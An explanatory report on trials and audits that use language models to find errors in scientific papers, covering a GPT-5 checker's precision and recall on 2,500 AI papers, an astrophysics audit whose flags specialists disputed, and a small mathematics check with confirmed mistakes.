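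An experienced editor rated each review from 1 to 5 on eight questions. The models averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviewers. For useful comments on the writing, organisation, tables and figures, the models averaged 3.72 and the human reviewers 1.80. These gaps are large, but 25 reviews of the same five papers are much weaker evidence than reviews of 25 papers, and only one editor did the rating. The ratings also measure how good a review seems to an editor, so a confident, well-organised review could score highly even if several of its objections were false.

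The models are also old: GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5 and two early Gemini models. The team plans to add ratings from a second editor and a survey of authors, who could better judge which criticisms were wrong.

### How far the trials covered figures

None of these trials reports how many figure errors the models found. The models in Kim's study received the figures, and GPT-5 had instructions to verify figures, equations and proofs in the correctness stage at AAAI. But neither survey gives separate results for images, and the planted errors at AAAI were edits to the papers' LaTeX source, which can change a caption or a table but not the contents of a photograph.

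Deisenroth et al. and Andreas et al. both warn that Google's tool may strip the images from very large PDFs and check only the text. This risk is greatest for papers with many high-resolution images, where duplications are also most likely. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff mention that the tool sometimes had trouble interpreting figures at STOC, whose papers are mostly mathematics.

The 44 biology and health papers in Kim's study are closer to the kind that contain duplicated images. Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in 3.8% of papers with blots and similar photographs. At that rate, we would expect about two of the 44 to contain one, far too few to test a model. A journal that already screens figures with Imagetwin or Proofig could run a better trial by giving the same manuscripts to a language model and having staff check the model's flags as they check the software's.

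## Audits of the published literature

A multiplication error in a study of kitchen utensils led to one of the first attempts to check published papers in bulk with language models. The study reported worrying amounts of flame retardants in black plastic utensils, and news outlets widely reported the warning. To calculate the safe daily dose for a 60-kilogram adult, the authors multiplied 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by 60 and got 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000. The exposure they estimated seemed close to the limit but was less than a tenth of it.

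The Black Spatula Project, an open-source effort founded by Steve Newman in late 2024, set out to test whether language models could catch errors in scientific papers. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, a summary of reporting by *Nature*, the group collected papers with proven errors and compared how well different prompts worked with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. It had analysed about 500 papers, at a cost of 15 cents to several dollars each.

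A second project, YesNoError, covered far more papers, over 37,000 in its first two months. It ran several o1 agents on each paper, each checking for a particular kind of error, such as a miscalculation, and a model then combined their results. Its website listed the flagged papers, although nobody had yet checked most of them, so a model's mistake could put a researcher's work on a public list of faulty papers.

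heise online gives Black Spatula's false alarm rate as about 10%, without defining it. If one flag in ten was wrong, that was an excellent result for models of that time. If one sound paper in ten received a false alarm, most of the flags in an ordinary batch of papers could be wrong, as in the earlier example of an editor with 1,000 submissions.

Newman told *Nature* that the project's biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the flags. YesNoError planned to pay them through ResearchHub, a platform that rewards reviewing and other scientific work with its own cryptocurrency. Payment might attract more reviewers, but few people can judge a specialised argument. Even at one hour per paper, checking 37,000 papers would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

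### A GPT-5 check of 2,500 AI papers

The audit in *To Err Is Human*, from December 2025, is more informative because the researchers checked a sample of the flags themselves. They built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen AI papers, 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from TMLR, a machine-learning journal. The checker works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 lists objective mistakes in the paper, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions.
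2. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each flag, removes any that seem wrong, and marks those that may be substantive.
3. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, sorts the remaining flags into four categories.
4. GPT-5 suggests a correction, or answers "No immediate fix" if the problem would need substantial rewriting.

The whole process costs less than $0.50 per paper, so at that price the audit cost less than $1,250.

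The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Most of the flags were for minor problems, such as a reference to the wrong equation. The checker marked at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. The definition of "substantive" is fairly broad, and includes both mistakes that could change some of a paper's results and mistakes that could confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious.

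Some of the mistakes were serious. A proof in a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control relied on the ratio between two probability distributions. One distribution put all its probability on a single action, while the other spread it evenly over a continuous range, so the ratio doesn't exist. According to the researcher who checked the flag, the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

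### How often the flags were right

To measure precision, the team randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. They divided the papers among themselves and examined all 316 flags, including the minor ones. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. If that rate held for the whole audit, about 2,000 of its roughly 11,650 flags would be false alarms, or slightly less than one per paper.

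This is much better evidence than a count of flags alone, but the people checking the flags had built the checker, and they read its explanation of each mistake before deciding, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The sample also came only from papers with a potentially substantive flag, which made up less than a third of the total, and precision could be higher or lower in the others. Outside experts could have judged a random sample of all the flags, mixed with some invented objections to test whether they rejected those.

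The 83.2% also can't be compared directly with the 6.1% that o3 scored on SPOT, because this audit counts any genuine mistake, even a wrong equation number. A model can therefore do well in the audit without finding the one error that would invalidate a paper.

Many of the false alarms came from garbled text. In one paper, the text recognition had dropped a square root sign, so the checker read a correct rate of 1/√n as 1/n and flagged it as wrong. In another, an "else" in some pseudocode ended up attached to the wrong condition because the indentation was lost. Unusual notation also caused trouble. One paper defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker reported that it wasn't one, perhaps because researchers normally use that letter for something else. The team found text recognition errors fairly easy to spot from the checker's explanations.

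The researchers' severity ratings also differed from the checker's. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker had marked 76 as substantive and the researchers marked 86, but only 62 were marked as substantive by both. The audit's figures for papers with substantive mistakes are therefore less reliable than its overall count.

The checker was better at finding mistakes than at correcting them. The team tested it on 240 of the confirmed mistakes. It suggested corrections for 207 of them, and 157 of those corrections were right. The paper reports a success rate of 75.8%, which counts only the mistakes for which the checker suggested a correction. Out of all 240, it corrected 65%.

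To measure recall, the researchers made three copies of each of five of their own papers and planted six errors in every copy. They ran the checker on each copy three times, and on average it found 60.0% of the 90 errors. Using their own papers helped them plant errors that made sense, but five papers by one group are a narrow sample.

Planting six errors in each copy may also have lowered the score. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested error detection on AI-generated economics papers and found that recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. On papers with a single error, the best model, Codex 5.6 Sol, reached 99% recall in July 2026, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models eighteen months earlier. Those errors all came from the study's own list of types, so recall may not be as high on other papers. But repeating the AI audit with a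 current model would probably find more mistakes than GPT-5 did.

### Does the mix of errors reflect the checker?

Mathematical mistakes made up 54.0% of the flags. This could be because AI papers contain many of them, or because GPT-5 is better at finding them than other errors. The checker's recall on the planted errors allows a rough correction for this difference. If it finds two-thirds of the mathematical mistakes, every 54 it flags stand for about 81 in the papers. The last column of this table is each category's share of the flags divided by its recall, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

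| Category | Share of flags (%) | Recall on planted errors (%) | Share adjusted for recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Text | 31.4 | 55.9 | 34.7 |
| Tables and figures | 9.3 | 61.9 | 9.3 |
| Cross-references | 5.3 | 53.8 | 6.1 |

The correction hardly changes the picture, and with only 90 planted errors the differences in recall could easily be due to chance.

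False alarms could have a larger effect if most of them were in mathematics, which seems likely given the problems with symbols and notation. If all of them were, mathematics would make up about 45% of the genuine mistakes before adjusting for recall and about 41% after, roughly the same share as text. So mathematical mistakes are probably common in AI papers, but the audit can't establish that they are the majority.

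The instructions and the choice of papers probably shaped the mix of errors found more than the checker's strengths did. The prompts told GPT-5 not to comment on experimental design, so the count would not include an unfair comparison between two methods. The team also excluded files larger than 10 MB, which would tend to remove papers with many high-resolution images. AI papers contain far more graphs and diagrams than photographs of cells or blots. The low share of errors in tables and figures therefore doesn't mean that figure problems are rare in science.

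### The rise at NeurIPS

The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The team sampled 100 NeurIPS papers per year, so chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. Flags per paper also rose at ICLR, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR, from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025.

Longer files could explain part of the increase. NeurIPS began requiring authors to include appendices in the main PDF only in 2024, so the checker had more material to search in later files. To control for this, the researchers reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. Both the number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake still rose.

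This makes a real increase more likely, but the checker's accuracy may also have changed with the age of the papers. GPT-5 had no search tool and sometimes relied on information from its training. In one 2018 paper, it correctly flagged a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs that the authors had described as having 30 million. For a 2025 paper, its training data might not cover the latest datasets and methods, so it could wrongly flag a correct statement about them. Authors who used Google's tool complained of mistakes about recent work. The 60 papers in the precision test are too few to show whether false alarms became more common from year to year. Having people check the same number of flags from 2021 and 2025 would help settle this.

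### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer used Claude Opus 5.5 for a much more ambitious audit. According to the announcement on X, the audit indexed about 150,000 papers, checked 50,000 for problems, and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most still uncorrected, in frequently cited work.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the audit checked the science of very few of the 50,000 papers. According to the audit's website, the initial screening covered 50,269 papers and looked for signs of carelessness or fraud, such as leftover chatbot text, phrases typical of paper mills, passages shared with other papers, and forgotten "TODO" notes. This screening found very little wrong. The detailed check covered the 200 most-cited papers and another 459 added later, and all 872 errors come from these 659.

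That is 1.3 major errors per paper. That rate is possible but would be surprising for a group that includes the field's most-cited papers, since many specialists have read and built on them. It seems more likely that the audit used a loose definition of "major error", raised many false alarms, or both.

Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at some of the errors in papers Torrey knew. The first error concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity, the proportion of its material heavier than helium. They wrote that their simulations agree with observations of how this relation has changed over cosmic time.

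Astronomers can't measure metallicity directly, so they compare the brightness of certain colours in a galaxy's light and convert the result to a metallicity with a formula called a calibration. Different calibrations can give different metallicities for the same galaxy. Claude objected that the agreement in the 2015 paper depends on using different calibrations for different periods. This concern is reasonable in principle, because a change of calibration can look like a change in the galaxies.

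Torrey thought that "simulations match observations" was perhaps a generous description, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. Torrey also criticised the audit's proposed correction for being hard to read, not even being a full sentence, and putting too much weight on a single calibration, PP04. The field generally avoids relying on any one calibration because of its known uncertainties. Torrey's defence of the 2015 claim is more convincing because Torrey is an author of one of the papers that criticise it.

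Durrett also discusses the fourth error on the list, which concerns a 2018 paper on simulating supernovae. In it, Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues claim that their method conserves momentum exactly. When a star at rest explodes, it pushes gas outwards in all directions, and these pushes have to cancel out. Claude objected that the method then multiplies the push on each neighbouring patch of gas by a separate factor, to account for effects too small for the simulation to resolve. For example, if two patches on opposite sides receive pushes of −1 and +1, and their factors are 2 and 3, the pushes become −2 and +3 and no longer cancel.

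A calculation can settle an objection like this, but not the dispute about calibrations. Someone first has to work out which quantity the paper claims to conserve and whether another step in the method restores the balance. A model that overlooks such a step will produce a convincing objection to a correct method.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are Claude's own mistakes and that the audit has made people spend time correcting AI instead of AI correcting people. Torrey looked at only a few flags, chosen from familiar papers, so the examples show that the headline figure is unreliable but not how many of the flags are wrong. Independent astrophysicists could estimate the share of real errors to within about 13 percentage points by checking a random sample of 60 flags.

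Errors in physics benchmarks can make current models look worse at physics than they are. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers re-examined answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. In most of the cases they audited, the fault was in the benchmark's solution, the question or the grading. After corrections, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another, although part of the rise may come from leaving out flawed questions.

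Those problems all had a definite final answer, but much of the material questioned in the astrophysics audit did not. A model can be very good at calculating and still misjudge what a field accepts as adequate evidence.

### Five flags from a few dozen mathematics papers

A much smaller check in mathematics had the opposite result. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of personal research interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed that all five mistakes were real. In some cases, there was a counterexample to a theorem as the paper stated it.

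One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote with Ramón Ruiz-Medina. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain functions incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. Ruiz-Medina had independently noticed the same mistake a few months earlier, which is unusually good confirmation of the model's finding.

Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but can't establish high precision. A model whose flags were right 80% of the time would get five in a row right about a third of the time. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that the number of missed mistakes is also unknown. A commenter, Michael Rozynski, warned that models could miss more mistakes than expected because they learn from a literature that itself contains mistakes.

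The AI flagged roughly one mathematics paper in seven, if "a few dozen" means about 36, while the GPT-5 checker flagged nearly every AI paper. The fields and models differ, and the threshold for reporting an error probably does too. A check that reports only clear mathematical mistakes will miss more small ones but give people far fewer objections to read.

### What it costs to confirm a flag

Running a model on a paper is now cheap, so most of the cost of an audit is the time people spend on its flags. This depends on how long each flag takes to check and how many of them are wrong:

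$$\text{time per confirmed error} = \frac{\text{time to check one flag}}{\text{precision}}$$

If a specialist needs ten minutes to check each flag, confirming one mistake takes an average of 12 minutes at the GPT-5 checker's precision of 83.2%, and almost three hours at the 6.1% that o3 scored on SPOT. Checking all 11,650 flags from the GPT-5 audit would take about a year of full-time work and cost far more than running the model.

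The time needed to check each flagged error varies greatly. Castillo-Ramirez explains that if someone says a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in a few minutes, whereas checking every proof in the paper could take weeks. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, so the mathematician needs to check only that case.

*To Err Is Human* includes the example of a 2021 ICLR paper on a way to turn a graph, a set of nodes with links between them, into a summary. Its theorem was that, under certain conditions, different graphs always produce different summaries. GPT-5 flagged a faulty step in the proof but gave no counterexample, so the theorem could still have been true.

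The human reviewer then constructed a counterexample from two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes in one graph start with the values 0 and 2, and those in the other with 1 and 3. The method updates every value by a fixed rule, and the theorem's conditions allow a rule that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The first graph's values become 1 and 3, and the second's become 0 and 2. The summary combines the old and new values, so both graphs produce the same summary of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the theorem is false.

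Checking this counterexample takes a minute or two, but finding it required someone who understood the theorem. An audit could save experts a lot of time by asking the model to supply a counterexample whenever it can, and by reviewing the errors flagged with counterexamples first. Formalisation could make the result more certain, but it would add little in a case this simple.

A single case cannot settle a disputed modelling choice. To judge the objection about metallicity, a reader must know which calibrations exist, how far they disagree, which observations were available in 2015, and how close a match must be before astronomers call it agreement. A researcher could redo the comparison with one calibration throughout, but this would take much longer than reading the flag. If the match were then somewhat worse, two experts could still disagree about whether the original claim was wrong or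 only generous.

Even when a counterexample is valid, someone still has to check how it affects the rest of the paper. A mathematician who posts on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a document with a counterexample to a lemma in one of their papers, and suspected that the sender had used AI. The counterexample was right, but the lemma was unnecessary and the main theorem of that section still held. While checking this, the mathematician noticed that the paper had earlier described a key definition incorrectly, which the sender had missed. All the later results depended on that definition. The mathematician believed they could fix the error, but expected the fix to be very fiddly.

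In Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's tests, the models' confidence scores were not accurate enough to identify which flags people could safely accept without checking. The price of finding half of the errors in their benchmark fell about 90-fold in a year, so the number of flags people could generate is growing much faster than the number of experts who can check them.

Castillo-Ramirez notes that journals rarely publish corrections and that specialists often know about mistakes that nobody has written down. The essay proposes a public record for each paper, showing which mistakes have been reported, confirmed, and fixed by the authors. This would avoid the problem with YesNoError's list of unchecked flags and keep several people from separately checking the same flag.

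### Failure to reproduce a result

All of these audits relied mainly on the text of the papers. An agent that can run code could also repeat the work and find errors that are not visible in the text. In an August 2026 talk, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) treats correctness and reproducibility as separate properties. A paper is correct if its claims survive appropriate checks, and reproducible if other people can inspect and rebuild the evidence.

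A result can be reproducible without being correct. Suppose a program accidentally includes the test images in a model's training data and reports 95% accuracy. Anyone who runs it again will get about 95%, but the claim will still be wrong. An agent would have to read the code or test the model on new images to discover the problem.

An agent may also fail to reproduce a sound result because the authors left out a setting, a software library has changed, the experiment needs more computing power than the agent has, or the agent made a mistake. A failed attempt is therefore a reason to investigate, and an audit that counted every failure as an error would overstate the number of faulty papers.

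Rerunning an experiment is most useful when it tests a specific doubt. In the robotics paper, the text gives 500 optimisation steps and the table gives 1,000. An agent with the original code could run both versions and compare the results with the published ones. If only the 500-step version matched, the table would probably be wrong. If both matched, the mistake would hardly matter, and if neither did, the authors would need to explain what they had run.
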